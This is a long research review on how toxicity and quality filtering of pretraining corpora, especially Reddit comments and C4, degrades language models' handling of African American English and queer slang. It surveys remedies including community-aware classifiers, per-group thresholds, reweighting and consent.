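Lower loss and lower perplexity are better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Adding 0.1 to the loss raises perplexity by about 10%, and adding 0.7 doubles it.

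Even before detoxification, the models in these studies predicted African American English (AAE) worse than White-aligned English, so the useful comparison is how much loss or perplexity rises for each afterwards.

### Steering GPT-2 away from toxic text

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four methods to a medium-sized version of GPT-2. All four relied on online comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic:

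- Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) trains GPT-2 further on the non-toxic comments only, so that it forgets some of the toxic language it learned earlier.
- PPLM attaches a toxicity classifier to GPT-2's internal calculations. While GPT-2 writes, PPLM keeps adjusting those calculations in whatever direction lowers the toxicity score.
- GeDi runs a second, smaller model alongside GPT-2 and combines the two sets of probabilities, which makes toxic wording less likely.
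- Output filtering has GPT-2 write ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

Of the four methods, only DAPT resembles data filtering, because it changes what the model learns from, but it starts with a model already trained on the unfiltered corpus. The other three steer the model while it writes or choose among its outputs. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* cites this experiment as evidence that filtering out identity markers can make a model worse for the group concerned, but the experiment did not filter any pretraining text.

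Xu and colleagues compared dialects using pairs of non-toxic tweets that say the same thing in AAE and in White-aligned English, so a difference in topic can't explain the results. To study identity mentions, they collected 1,000 non-toxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on those with identity mentions. Measured as loss, the second increase is about twice the first. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the tweets in African American English as on their White-aligned equivalents. The ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers increased GeDi's strength.

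A ratio of 400 probably describes a model too broken to use. GeDi's default strength produced nearly infinite perplexities, so the researchers used a hundredth of that strength for their main comparison. Some of the increase on every kind of tweet also comes from training the methods on comments and testing them on tweets. Output filtering does not affect perplexity, because it leaves GPT-2's probabilities unchanged.

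The researchers also asked crowdworkers to compare the detoxified models' output with ordinary GPT-2's. The prompts were the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, and three people judged each pair of continuations. All four methods reduced toxicity. More than 80% of annotators found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the prompt than GPT-2's, and they rated every method except DAPT as less fluent.

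Crowdworkers consistently gave lower ratings for relevance, fluency and style when the prompt was in AAE. The largest drop was in relevance, where they preferred GeDi's continuation half as often for AAE prompts as for White-aligned ones. One prompt described confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman. GeDi continued the White-aligned version with a grammatical but odd clause about what she should wear, and the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

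Fifty prompts per dialect is a small sample, and crowdworkers who don't speak AAE may judge its style poorly. But both continuations in each pair followed the same prompt, which limits how much that could distort the result. The crowdworkers did not rate any prompts chosen for their identity mentions, so the evidence on those prompts comes from perplexity alone.

Xu and colleagues attribute these failures to the labelled comments, in which AAE and identity words appear too often among the toxic examples. A data filter trained on the same labels would make similar errors. It would make them only once, before training, and the model would then learn from the remaining text, whereas a method such as PPLM applies the classifier every time the model generates text.

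### Training on filtered web pages

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained one model on C4 and three more on versions of C4 that excluded every document above a Perspective threshold. Each model had 1.4 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

They then repeated the *RealToxicityPrompts* test, in which a model continues each opening 25 times. The table gives the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation, followed by the loss on web documents that Perspective had scored as very low or high in toxicity.

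| Threshold | Documents kept | Toxic continuation, non-toxic openings | Toxic continuation, toxic openings | Loss, documents scoring below 0.1 | Loss, documents scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added filter | 100% | 44% | 87% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Filtering clearly made the models less toxic, and human raters confirmed this. But at a threshold of 0.2, the model's perplexity on high-scoring documents rose by about 70%, while its loss on low-scoring ones barely changed. A developer may welcome that if the high-scoring documents are abuse, but if they include harmless queer slang, the model has become worse at predicting that too.

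These filters were also very strict. Only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more, so at least 96% of what the mildest filter deleted was text that Perspective rated more likely harmless than toxic. The strictest filter removed 78% of the corpus, and the model trained on the rest predicted text about as well as a model less than a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. This filter lowered the larger model's accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage from 50.1% to 34.9%.

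Welbl and colleagues compared filtering's effect across groups by measuring the model's loss on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and about people of different ethnic backgrounds. Without filtering, the model predicted sentences about women and men almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for women. Among the ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans were initially the easiest to predict, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, but filtering raised their loss the most.

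The test sentences come from an encyclopedia, so pornography and swearing in them can't explain the difference. Sexual content in the training data may still explain it indirectly, if web pages that mention women or Hispanic people are more often sexual and the filter removed them for that reason.

The researchers used tweets to test the effect on dialect. The unfiltered model already had a loss of 5.53 on AAE and 4.77 on White-aligned English, so its perplexity was about twice as high on AAE. Filtering widened the gap. This is the most direct evidence that filtering a corpus by toxicity score makes a model worse at AAE.

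Some of the extra loss could come from training on less text, which might hurt rare dialects more than common ones. A model trained on an equally small random sample of C4 would have been a useful control for this, but the experiment did not include one.

### When the toxicity score misleads

Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective's toxicity scores became less reliable as their models improved. Human raters considered most of the high-scoring continuations from strongly detoxified models harmless. Of the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept filtering until that score reached zero might mainly be teaching the model not to mention gay people.

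The score also exaggerated differences between dialects. When prompted with AAE tweets, the unfiltered model produced at least one continuation scored as toxic 72% of the time, compared with 59% for White-aligned tweets. For the most heavily filtered model, the figures were 22% and 14%. Human raters, who judged 100 continuations for each model and dialect, found no clear difference between dialects in either model.

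Loss can mislead in the other direction, by hiding a bias. Suppose a developer filters a model's output instead of its training data, and the filter lets any given text through with a probability of at least ε. The system then produces that text at least ε times as often as before, so for a text of n tokens

increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

If the filter blocked 99% of 100-token texts about lesbians, the loss on those texts would rise by at most 0.046 per token. A test of the chatbot's loss would barely show this change, even though the chatbot would hardly ever mention lesbians. A small gap in loss is therefore only weak evidence of fairness, though a large gap is good evidence of bias.

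Output filtering also reduced toxicity more than data filtering did. With output filtering, the model trained on ordinary C4 produced a toxic continuation for 5% of non-toxic openings, compared with 17% for the model trained with the strictest data filter. Combining methods gave the lowest toxicity, but a developer who mainly wants non-toxic output doesn't have to delete most of the corpus.

### What other abilities a model loses

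Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile. They tested five Perspective thresholds and used a copy of C4 made without its word-list filter. The table shows how each threshold changed average scores on a large set of question-answering tests, most of them unrelated to toxicity.

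| Threshold | Training data kept | Change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

Removing the 2% of the data with the highest toxicity scores caused no measurable loss in performance. The losses at stricter thresholds were small, and since the researchers trained each model only once, differences of a few tenths of a percent may be chance. Less training data could also account for some of the decline, but not all of it, because removing the *least* toxic 8% of the data improved performance by 1.7%. Documents with high toxicity scores tended to be longer and better written, and books had the most toxic text of any source.

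The models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxic text. On every test of recognition, the best model was trained without the least toxic documents. Welbl and colleagues found a similar but modest effect. A toxicity classifier trained on the internal calculations of their most heavily filtered model had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the unfiltered one. Someone who reports homophobic abuse to a chatbot may need it to understand the kind of language that a filter removes.

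The thresholds in the two studies aren't equivalent, so a developer can't copy one and expect the same result. A threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of the data from the copy of C4 that Longpre and colleagues used, although only 0.6% of documents in ordinary C4 score that high. The missing word list explains some of the difference, and so might the greater length of toxic documents, if the 24% refers to the amount of text. The researchers may also have scored long documents differently.

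Quality filtering improved the models' question answering and their recognition of toxic text, but it also led them to write more toxic text.

In one of these experiments, the researchers removed the Pile's collection of pages linked from Reddit, about 7% of the data. Toxic generation fell by 5.2%, recognition of toxicity by 1.5% and question answering by 1.4%. These drops came from removing all the linked pages, including harmless ones. None of the results are broken down by minority group.

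### Chatbots trained on filtered Reddit comments

The comparison most relevant to Reddit is in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020). The researchers, at Facebook, trained 400-million-parameter chatbots from scratch on Reddit comments from Pushshift, with and without filtering. One filter removed an exchange if a classifier flagged either the response or the conversation before it, which left 70% of the data. The other removed everything a person had written if the classifier flagged more than 12% of their posts, which left 30%.

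Both filters made the chatbot safer, but filtering individual exchanges worked significantly better than filtering by author, even though it kept more than twice as much text. The researchers suggest this is because many people who are rarely toxic still write the occasional toxic comment, which the author filter keeps.

The 12% limit also looks too low. A similar classifier flagged 16.5% of human replies in the researchers' Reddit test set, so someone could lose their entire comment history despite being flagged slightly less often than average. If the classifier overrates the offensiveness of AAE or queer slang, people who write that way would be especially likely to be removed this way. The study did not check who the removed authors were.

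The Facebook team also expected chatbots trained on filtered data to respond badly to abuse. Chatbots often copy words from the message they are answering, and one trained without examples of insults has not learned a better response.

*Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) studies how chatbots respond to offensive comments. The team collected 2,000 Reddit threads, half of them chosen because a classifier had marked the last comment as offensive, and had DialoGPT and GPT-3 reply to them. Crowdworkers labeled each reply as offensive or not, and as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral.

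Filtering DialoGPT's training data with a word list clearly reduced swearing in its replies. Only 3.35% of its offensive replies (about six of 179) contained profanity, compared with 40% of GPT-3's and 66% of Reddit users'. Its replies could still be offensive without any listed words, most often through personal attacks.

DialoGPT could also be offensive by agreeing with an offensive comment. In a separate test with 500 offensive threads, a classifier judged that DialoGPT agreed with the last comment 13.8% of the time. Human raters, who checked 250 threads, found agreement in 21.2%. The human figure is probably more reliable because the classifier was poor at recognising agreement. In the labelled threads, DialoGPT was almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a harmless one.

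DialoGPT may have learned to agree with offensive comments by training on replies from Reddit users, who agreed with 42% of the offensive comments they answered and 13% of the harmless ones. Baheti and colleagues suggest that people who disagree with an offensive comment often don't reply. DialoGPT's filter would do little to correct this imbalance. It would keep "So true" as a reply to a racist comment but remove an objection that repeats a slur from the comment. In principle, that could even increase the share of agreement in the training data.

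The published results can't confirm this, because they include no unfiltered DialoGPT for comparison. GPT-3's replies agreed with abuse more often, but GPT-3 was about 500 times as large and trained on different text. The study does show that a chatbot trained on Reddit comments filtered with a word list can still produce replies that agree with abuse.

### Newer and larger models

The models in these experiments are old and small. Current assistants are far larger and also go through post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant and could repair some of the damage from filtering or add to it.

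*DataDecide* (2025) trained small models on 25 different mixes of data. Veloso and colleagues tested the largest model (about 1 billion parameters) from each mix on their harmless queer slang sentences. All 25 were worse at predicting slang from Black and Latino communities than slang with no particular ethnic origin.

They also checked whether Dolma's filters could explain which slang terms its model predicted badly. Terms were significantly harder to predict in sentences with low quality scores, but not in sentences with high toxicity scores. The researchers suspect that quality filters remove more queer slang than toxicity classifiers do. That is plausible, since Dolma's hate detector flagged only about 8% of the sentences. But unusual wording could both lower a quality score and be hard to predict, even if no filter had removed anything. Separating these explanations would require training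 the same model without the quality filter.

Models that showed less bias against LGBTQ people on a stereotype test tended to be worse at predicting queer slang, although the correlation was weak (−0.34) and could be due to chance. One explanation is that much of the text about queer people in these corpora is hostile or written by outsiders, so a model trained on more of it learns both the vocabulary and the prejudice. If so, filtering could reduce both a model's stereotypes and its understanding of queer slang.

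Among models trained on Dolma, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, larger ones predicted slang from every community better. They still predicted it less well than the same sentences rewritten in standard English, and the improvement with size may not continue in models as large as current assistants.

*UniDetox* (2025) reduced toxicity in somewhat larger models, of about 7 billion parameters, using text generated by GPT-2. This suggests that a detoxification method developed on a small model can transfer to a larger one, and its side effects might transfer too. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that adding toxic text to pretraining data made models less toxic once researchers steered them. None of these studies repeats the comparison of African American English and White-aligned English on a large, post-trained model whose corpus was filtered.

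### From deleted text to harm for users

The argument that filtering harms minority users depends on six links, and the evidence for them varies a great deal:

1. *Filters flag harmless text by or about minority groups too often.* Researchers have measured this repeatedly, mostly on web pages. Deas and colleagues and others disagree about how large the effect is for particular filters.
2. *The group's share of the corpus falls.* Dodge and colleagues measured this for AAE and C4's word list. For Reddit comments it is an inference.
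3. *The model becomes worse at predicting the group's language.* Welbl and colleagues measured this for AAE, but their mildest filter removed 15% of documents, which is at least twice the share of web text that Ai2's chosen threshold removed.
4. *Worse prediction leads to worse replies.* The crowdworkers' ratings of GPT-2 support this for AAE, but they concern detoxification, not data filtering.
5. *The problem survives post-training.* This is mostly inferred. Longpre and colleagues trained every model further on each task before testing it, and differences caused by the pretraining data remained. That kind of training is much narrower than what a modern assistant receives.
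6. *Users suffer as a result.* This is an argument, not a measurement. AAE speakers might have to switch to White-aligned English to get a useful answer, or might stop using the system.

The fifth link is probably the weakest. In the Facebook experiments, further training on polite conversations cut the share of replies that a classifier flagged in ordinary chat from 8.1% to 1.8%. But when people deliberately provoked the politely trained chatbot, it gave acceptable replies only 55% of the time, about the same as before. Post-training can evidently change what a model usually does without removing what it learned earlier. These results don't show whether post-training can also supply language that the model never learned.

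Even clear evidence of harm to users would not show that data filtering caused it, because many assistants also have guardrails, separate models that check messages and block those they classify as unsafe. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* tested three guardrails on web sentences, and all three flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people. The figures for Meta's Llama Guard were 38.1% and 21.5%. They have the same uncertain denominator as the paper's results for filters, so they may not reflect rates in ordinary text. Still, a chatbot's refusal to discuss being transgender could come from a guardrail, in which case restoring the deleted Reddit comments to the training data would not fix it.

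A fair test would compare models trained on two equally large sets of Reddit comments, one filtered in the usual way and the other reduced at random. Researchers would give both models the same post-training and no guardrails, then ask LGBTQ people and speakers of African American English to use them without knowing which was which.

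## Remedies that change what is selected

Developers could still filter but reduce these losses by judging comments more accurately, deleting less text around each offensive passage, or compensating for deletions by adding similar text or giving it more weight. Researchers have tried most of these ideas in some form, but seldom on Reddit training data. Two of the most informative tests concern medicine and pictures.

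### Telling a classifier which community a comment came from

Dolma stores the subreddit's name with every Reddit document, but its toxicity classifiers don't use it. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2022), in *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context*, tested whether the name helps a classifier pick out derogatory comments. They trained BERT, an older language model, on roughly 40,000 Reddit comments containing slurs, which they had labelled in 2020. They gave one version only the comment and another the subreddit's name as well. The table shows the share of each kind of comment that a classifier marked as derogatory, so the first column of figures should be high and the others low.

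| Classifier | Derogatory | Quoted, discussed or otherwise non-derogatory | Reclaimed | Unrelated meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 70.8% | 53.1% | 53.2% | 10.7% |
| BERT, comment only | 88.1% | 10.3% | 47.2% | 6.3% |
| BERT, comment and subreddit | 88.1% | 9.0% | 39.6% | 5.1% |

Adding the name cut the number of wrongly flagged comments by 14%, from about 2,100 to 1,820, and the classifier still caught as much abuse. One comment it no longer flagged came from someone who introduced themselves with a slur for transgender people and added that "some of us are actually really cool".

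This gain is modest, since the classifier still flagged two in five reclaimed uses, and the corpus has so few of these that the improvement amounts to about 42 comments. Including the name corrected 1,364 of BERT's errors but introduced 1,067 new ones, presumably because people sometimes insult each other in supportive subreddits and argue back in hostile ones.

Most of BERT's improvement over Perspective came from training on labelled slurs, before Kurrek and colleagues added subreddit names. The comparison favours BERT, because they trained and tested it on comments from the same collection. Even so, a developer with a limited budget should probably spend it on relevant examples first.

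The researchers also tried adding the names of the five subreddits whose users overlapped most with those of the comment's own subreddit. They did this to help with small communities, but it made little difference. A developer could still use the overlaps to check a subreddit blocklist for communities that don't belong there, since the nearest neighbours of r/gaybros were other gay communities and those of r/CoonTown were other racist ones.

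BERT is much slower than fastText, but a developer could run it only on comments that a faster filter had already flagged. Nobody seems to have filtered a corpus with such a classifier and then trained a language model on the result.

### Asking the communities concerned

Khalid, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Suum Cuique*, reason that communities police their own language, so if members often write in a certain way, they probably don't find it offensive. The researchers trained a separate BERT classifier on each of five groups of subreddits (African American, South Asian, Hispanic, Native American and Hawaiian) to score how closely a text resembles that community's comments. If a toxicity classifier flags a text that has a high community score, they propose to "reset" the decision and have a community member or a more suitable program review it.

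They have not tested the reset, but a small user study suggests how well it would work. Two African American and two South Asian Reddit users judged texts that toxicity classifiers had flagged and that closely resembled their own community's comments. The South Asian judges agreed that 60 of their 78 texts were inoffensive and that only three were offensive. One of the texts was a complaint about biryani that included a swear word. The African American judges agreed that 27 of their 80 texts were inoffensive and 31 were offensive. Automatically restoring every such text would therefore have worked well for the South Asian community but rather badly for the African American one.

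A high community score shows that a comment resembles the community's writing, but people insult each other in their own dialect too. The scores may also be less specific than they seem, because Khalid and colleagues trained each classifier to distinguish one minority community from the other four, not from Reddit in general. Human review would avoid some of these errors, but it is slow. If the reset selected 1% of a corpus of 377 million comments, and each took ten seconds to read, reviewers would need more than 10,000 hours.

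Developers could instead have community members label the comments used to train the classifier. Chance and colleagues found low agreement among such annotators, which makes this difficult, but their results also suggest better questions to ask. For all three slurs, annotators agreed more about whether a use was derogatory than about what kind of reclaiming it involved, so a developer might do better to ask only whether a use is derogatory. Some disagreements arose from differences in background knowledge. One annotator took a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment" to be about Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense.

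A developer could also train the classifier to predict the share of annotators who would report a comment, instead of the majority vote. If four of six annotators would report a comment, the classifier would learn to predict two thirds. The filter could then remove only comments that nearly everyone would report. This would keep more disputed text, including some that many members of the group find hateful.

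A large company could afford these labels. Chance and colleagues paid 21 people $45 each to label 100 posts each, which comes to about $3 per post for six to nine opinions. At that price, labeling 40,000 comments would cost around $126,000. Finding willing people may be harder. Of the 54 who signed up, 33 did not complete the task, which consisted largely of reading slurs against their own group.

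### A separate threshold for each group

If a classifier gives harmless comments in African American English (AAE) higher offensiveness scores than other harmless comments, a developer can keep the classifier unchanged and raise the removal threshold for AAE comments until the false positive rates for the two groups match.

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 Reddit comments are in African American English (AAE), and that 5% of the comments in each dialect are abusive. At a threshold of 0.4, the filter catches 80% of the abuse in both dialects, but it flags 10% of the harmless AAE comments and only 2% of the other harmless comments. Raising the threshold for AAE comments to 0.7 lowers their false positive rate to 2%, but the filter then catches only 60% of the abuse in AAE.

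| AAE comments removed | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, out of 950 | 95 | 19 |
| Abusive, out of 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Abusive share of all removed | 30% | 61% |

The corpus gains 76 harmless AAE comments and 10 abusive ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad the ten are, and some of them may be aimed at other Black users. The filter now removes harmless comments at the same rate in AAE as in other dialects, but it catches a smaller share of the abuse written in AAE. Only a more accurate classifier could equalise both rates.

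The developer also has to identify which comments are in AAE, which on Reddit means guessing the author's dialect from the text. If a dialect classifier recognised 70% of the harmless AAE comments, and the rest were still filtered at the old threshold, the false positive rate for all harmless AAE comments would be 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%, more than twice the target. The more lenient threshold might also apply to a racist imitating AAE. For reclaimed slurs, the developer would have to guess the race or sexuality of millions of users, which creates a surveillance risk.

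Equalising the rates by topic is easier, because a developer can pick out comments that mention lesbians without guessing anything about the authors. In either case, people have to judge which comments are harmless, and measuring a rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 harmless comments per group.

No published study appears to have tried setting a separate threshold for each group when filtering Reddit training data. Apertus's developers did something similar by using a separate cut-off for each language, but they equalised the share of all text removed, not the share of harmless text removed.

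### Filtering by conditional likelihood

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, tried to catch hateful documents that contain no listed words. The researchers, at the AI company Cohere, used a language model as the judge:

1. Train a model on the unfiltered corpus.
2. Write short "trigger phrases" that express the views to be removed, such as a white supremacist slogan.
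3. Place each phrase after the opening of each document, and have the model calculate how likely the phrase is at that point.
4. Remove the document if any phrase is too likely.

With d for the document and t for a trigger phrase, the score is

score(d) = the highest value of log p(t | d) over all phrases t

This method scores a document by how likely a phrase such as a racist slogan is to follow it, so a racist essay scores higher than a recipe even if the essay is politely worded. Ngo and colleagues tested it on offensive material, using phrases about racism, jingoism and hate speech, but they used C4 and other web pages, not Reddit comments.

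Eleven Cohere employees labelled a sample of the results. They judged 9.4% of the documents flagged for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.7% of those marked to keep. The method therefore finds harmful text far better than chance, but 83.2% of the documents it flagged were ordinary harmless text, and another 5.9% explained or opposed hateful views.

The documents proposed for removal seem to be the top-scoring tenth of the corpus. If so, removing them all would delete about 61% of the harmful documents, 9% of the ordinary harmless ones and 45% of those that explain or oppose hateful views. The last group matters most for minority-group discussion, and many of its documents score high because an article about racism also makes a racist slogan more likely. The researchers finally chose a stricter limit that removed only 3.7% of the corpus, so the actual losses were smaller, but they did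 not report separate labels for that set.

Models trained on the remaining text produced output that Perspective scored as less toxic than that of models trained on a corpus filtered only with a word list. They also did better on two standard language tests, though models trained on unfiltered text did best. The method found harmful text more reliably with phrases about politics than with phrases about sexism or homophobia, which makes it less promising for anti-LGBTQ abuse. It also takes a lot of compute, because the ranking was unreliable with models of 355 million parameters or fewer, and a model of 1.5 billion had to process the opening of every document.

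Ngo and colleagues also made a change that took much less work. They edited a standard word list before using it so that it would no longer remove mentions of identities such as "asian".

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A filter could also work on individual tokens, keeping a history of a gay bar in the training data while stopping the model from learning to produce the slur it quotes. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this kind of filter on medical text, but not on offensive language.

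A classifier first labels each token as wanted or unwanted. Training then ignores the model's predictions of the unwanted tokens. With mᵢ equal to 0 for an unwanted token and 1 for any other, the loss becomes

loss = −(m₁ ln p₁ + m₂ ln p₂ + … + mₙ ln pₙ) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

The milder version, called loss masking, still gives the model the unwanted tokens as context for the words that follow. The stricter version replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

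The aim was to make models bad at medicine while leaving their knowledge of biology intact. Token filtering did this with less damage to biology than deleting whole documents, and its advantage grew with model size. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the stricter version of token filtering hurt performance on medical text as much as cutting the computing power used for training by a factor of about 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering.

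The medical models had no trouble recognising medical questions, although Longpre and colleagues had found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity. After further training to refuse medical questions, models trained with the stricter filter refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests.

Rathi and Radford explain that toxicity may be different from medical text because toxic comments consist mostly of familiar words, combined in ways that make them toxic. A model that has hardly seen any medical terms can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar words. Rathi and Radford's filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, even though they could tell both from other subjects. By analogy, a model trained with slurs masked might notice that a sentence contains a slur but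 have trouble telling an insult from a joke between friends.

A filter that masks tokens must also choose which ones to mask. In "People like you shouldn't be allowed near children," no single word is offensive, so the filter would have to mask most of the sentence or none of it. Masking a reclaimed slur would keep the rest of the comment, which is better than deleting the whole comment, but the model would not be trained to use the word affectionately.

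Rathi and Radford show that developers can make up for an inaccurate classifier by lowering its threshold and removing more text. That works when the goal is to remove all medical knowledge, but a developer who wants to keep harmless queer slang would lose more of it.

### Giving the remaining text more weight

OpenAI ran into a similar problem after filtering violent and sexual pictures out of the training data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, models trained on the filtered data sometimes produced more images of men and fewer of women than models trained on the original data.

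Its remedy was to reweight the remaining images, so that each image of a kind that had become rarer counted for more in training. In general, the weight for an example x is

w(x) = (share of x-like examples before filtering) / (share of x-like examples after filtering)

Developers usually can't calculate these shares for whole images or texts, but they can estimate the ratio by training a classifier on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered examples. If the classifier gives x a probability d of coming from the unfiltered set, the estimated ratio is w(x) = d / (1 − d).

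In the example based on C4's word list, filtering reduced AAE from 1% of documents to 0.62%. Each remaining AAE document would get a weight of 1 / 0.62, so it would influence training about 1.6 times as much as an ordinary document.

The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* reports that filtering DALL·E 2's training data reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. After reweighting, the changes were about 1% and −1%. Filtering had therefore lowered the ratio of "woman" to "man" by about 8.5%, and reweighting cut that gap to about 2%. This is a large correction, but the figures describe only the balance of the training data. They also come from pictures and captions, and a filter for Reddit comments might leave much less text to reweight.

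Reweighting can't restore a kind of text that filtering has removed entirely. If a word list has deleted every comment that contains "dyke", giving the remaining comments about lesbians a weight of 1.6 doesn't bring back those that used the word with pride. The formula can't assign a weight to that kind of comment because its share after filtering is zero.

The classifier gives high weights to anything that resembles what the filter removed, including abuse that slipped through. To avoid this, a developer would have to base the weights on the group or dialect alone, regardless of how offensive the text looks. Large weights would also make the model train repeatedly on the same few posts, which increases the risk that it memorises them.

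OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that loosening the filters for sexual and violent images enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women. OpenAI relied partly on later safeguards, such as ChatGPT's refusals, to handle unwanted requests. A developer who filters Reddit could similarly loosen the filter by raising the toxicity score at which text is removed, but would then have to rely more on later safeguards to prevent harm.

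### Adding text from the communities

If too little text is left to reweight, developers can look for more. In *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) tested how extra text affects models' stereotypes about LGBTQ people. They asked 295 LGBTQ people which stereotypes had harmed them and turned the answers into 45,540 pairs of sentences, such as "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful." A model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns the stereotype a higher probability when the sentence is about LGBTQ people, and the ideal score is 50.

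They then gave 16 finished models further training, either on about 119,000 news articles about LGBTQ issues or on 4.3 million tweets about LGBTQ topics. The right-hand column of the table is derived from the 16 models' individual scores.

| Version of the models | Average bias score | Average distance from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 66.5 | 16.5 |
| After news articles | 57.2 | 9.2 |
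| After tweets | 49.5 | 7.5 |

The models trained on tweets were almost perfectly balanced on average, partly because scores above and below 50 cancelled out. Half of the 16 models ended up below 50, meaning they assigned higher probability to the stereotypes when these were about straight or cisgender people. The largest GPT-2 model went from 66 to 37. Measured by distance from 50, the tweets still did better than the news, but by a much smaller margin.

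Further training helped least with stereotypes about smaller groups, such as nonbinary and asexual people, and training on the news articles worsened the average score for asexual people. Felkner and colleagues suggest labelling the added text by group and balancing it.

They think the tweets worked better because they came directly from the community. This is plausible, but they found the tweets by searching for anti-trans bill numbers and hashtags such as #transrightsarehumanrights. Straight allies use those hashtags too, and people write differently when campaigning against a law than when asking for dating advice. Support subreddits would give a broader picture of everyday life. The study also added the text to already trained models, so it doesn't show the effect of including the same text in pretraining, where it would be a tiny share of the corpus.

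A better bias score doesn't show that a model understands queer slang, either, so a developer would have to test that separately.

### Publishing what the filter removed

Documenting a filter lets other people find its mistakes, though it doesn't restore any text by itself. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* recommends that developers publish their word lists and how often each list flags text about different identity groups, and that they consult members of those groups. *Ethics Whitepaper* (Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024), a guide to research on language models, recommends that developers justify their choice of filters, test them for bias and publish a datasheet, a structured description of a dataset's contents and purpose.

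Developers should run every filter on the same random sample of unfiltered text so that the flag rates are comparable. If they report what each filter removed in sequence, text that several filters would have caught is counted only under the first. For Reddit, developers could also list the subreddits that lost the largest share of their comments, which would have shown whether Dolma's 10% rule had removed a support community.

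This takes few resources compared with training a model, although counting text by dialect brings back the errors of dialect classifiers. Publishing the filtered-out comments themselves is riskier, because it would create a convenient collection of slurs, sexual posts and personal confessions. A list of comment IDs would let researchers look up the comments that are still public, but not those their authors had since deleted.

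There is little evidence that developers change their methods when others find a problem. The developer of the Dutch model Fietje, for example, used a strict word list three years after Dodge and colleagues advised against blocklists.

### Consent, privacy and caricature

All these remedies assume that people want their writing in the corpus, but many have never been asked. Ungless and colleagues point out that people often don't know that companies collect their public posts to train language models, and that a website's terms of use may not be enough for informed consent. Someone who posts in a subreddit for closeted gay men may be glad that strangers can find the advice there but still not want a company to train on it.

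The risk is greater when developers collect a community's text on purpose. A file of posts from transgender support subreddits, with account names, is close to a list of transgender people. Ungless and colleagues warn that compiling labelled datasets of some communities, including queer people, may not be safe. Models can also reproduce personal details from their training data, and removing a post from the corpus later doesn't remove it from a model already trained on it. A clumsy filter that deletes a teenager's post about coming out does at least prevent a model from learning and repeating her personal details from that post.

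One proposal is to ask subreddit moderators what privacy their members expect. Its proponents point to the Indigenous data sovereignty movement, which holds that communities should have a say in what others collect about them and how they use it. Volunteer moderators can't consent for every member, but they would know whether a community regards its discussions as public. For old archives, many moderators and authors will be impossible to reach. Deleting account names and leaving out the most sensitive subreddits would reduce the privacy risk, but would also lose some of the text that the remedies are meant to save.

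Adding more text labeled as AAE can also add more caricature. Deas and colleagues found song lyrics and companies' attempts at slang in C4's AAE text, so doubling the weight of everything that a dialect classifier labels as AAE would double their influence along with that of real conversation. It would be better to add transcripts of conversations whose speakers had agreed to this use, even if that yields much less text.

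### Understanding a dialect and writing in it

A developer might add African American English (AAE) to a corpus so that a chatbot understands users who write in it, or so that the chatbot can reply in it. Users may want a chatbot to understand AAE without replying in it. Finch and colleagues (2025) found that African American users preferred chatbots that did not write in AAE.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for help with a letter and writes, "My landlord been knew the heater was broke." In AAE, "been knew" means that the landlord has known for a long time, which could matter a great deal in a dispute over repairs. A chatbot that has learned too little AAE might miss this meaning or treat the phrase as a typing error. If it understands the sentence, it can write the letter in standard English, as most tenants would probably want.

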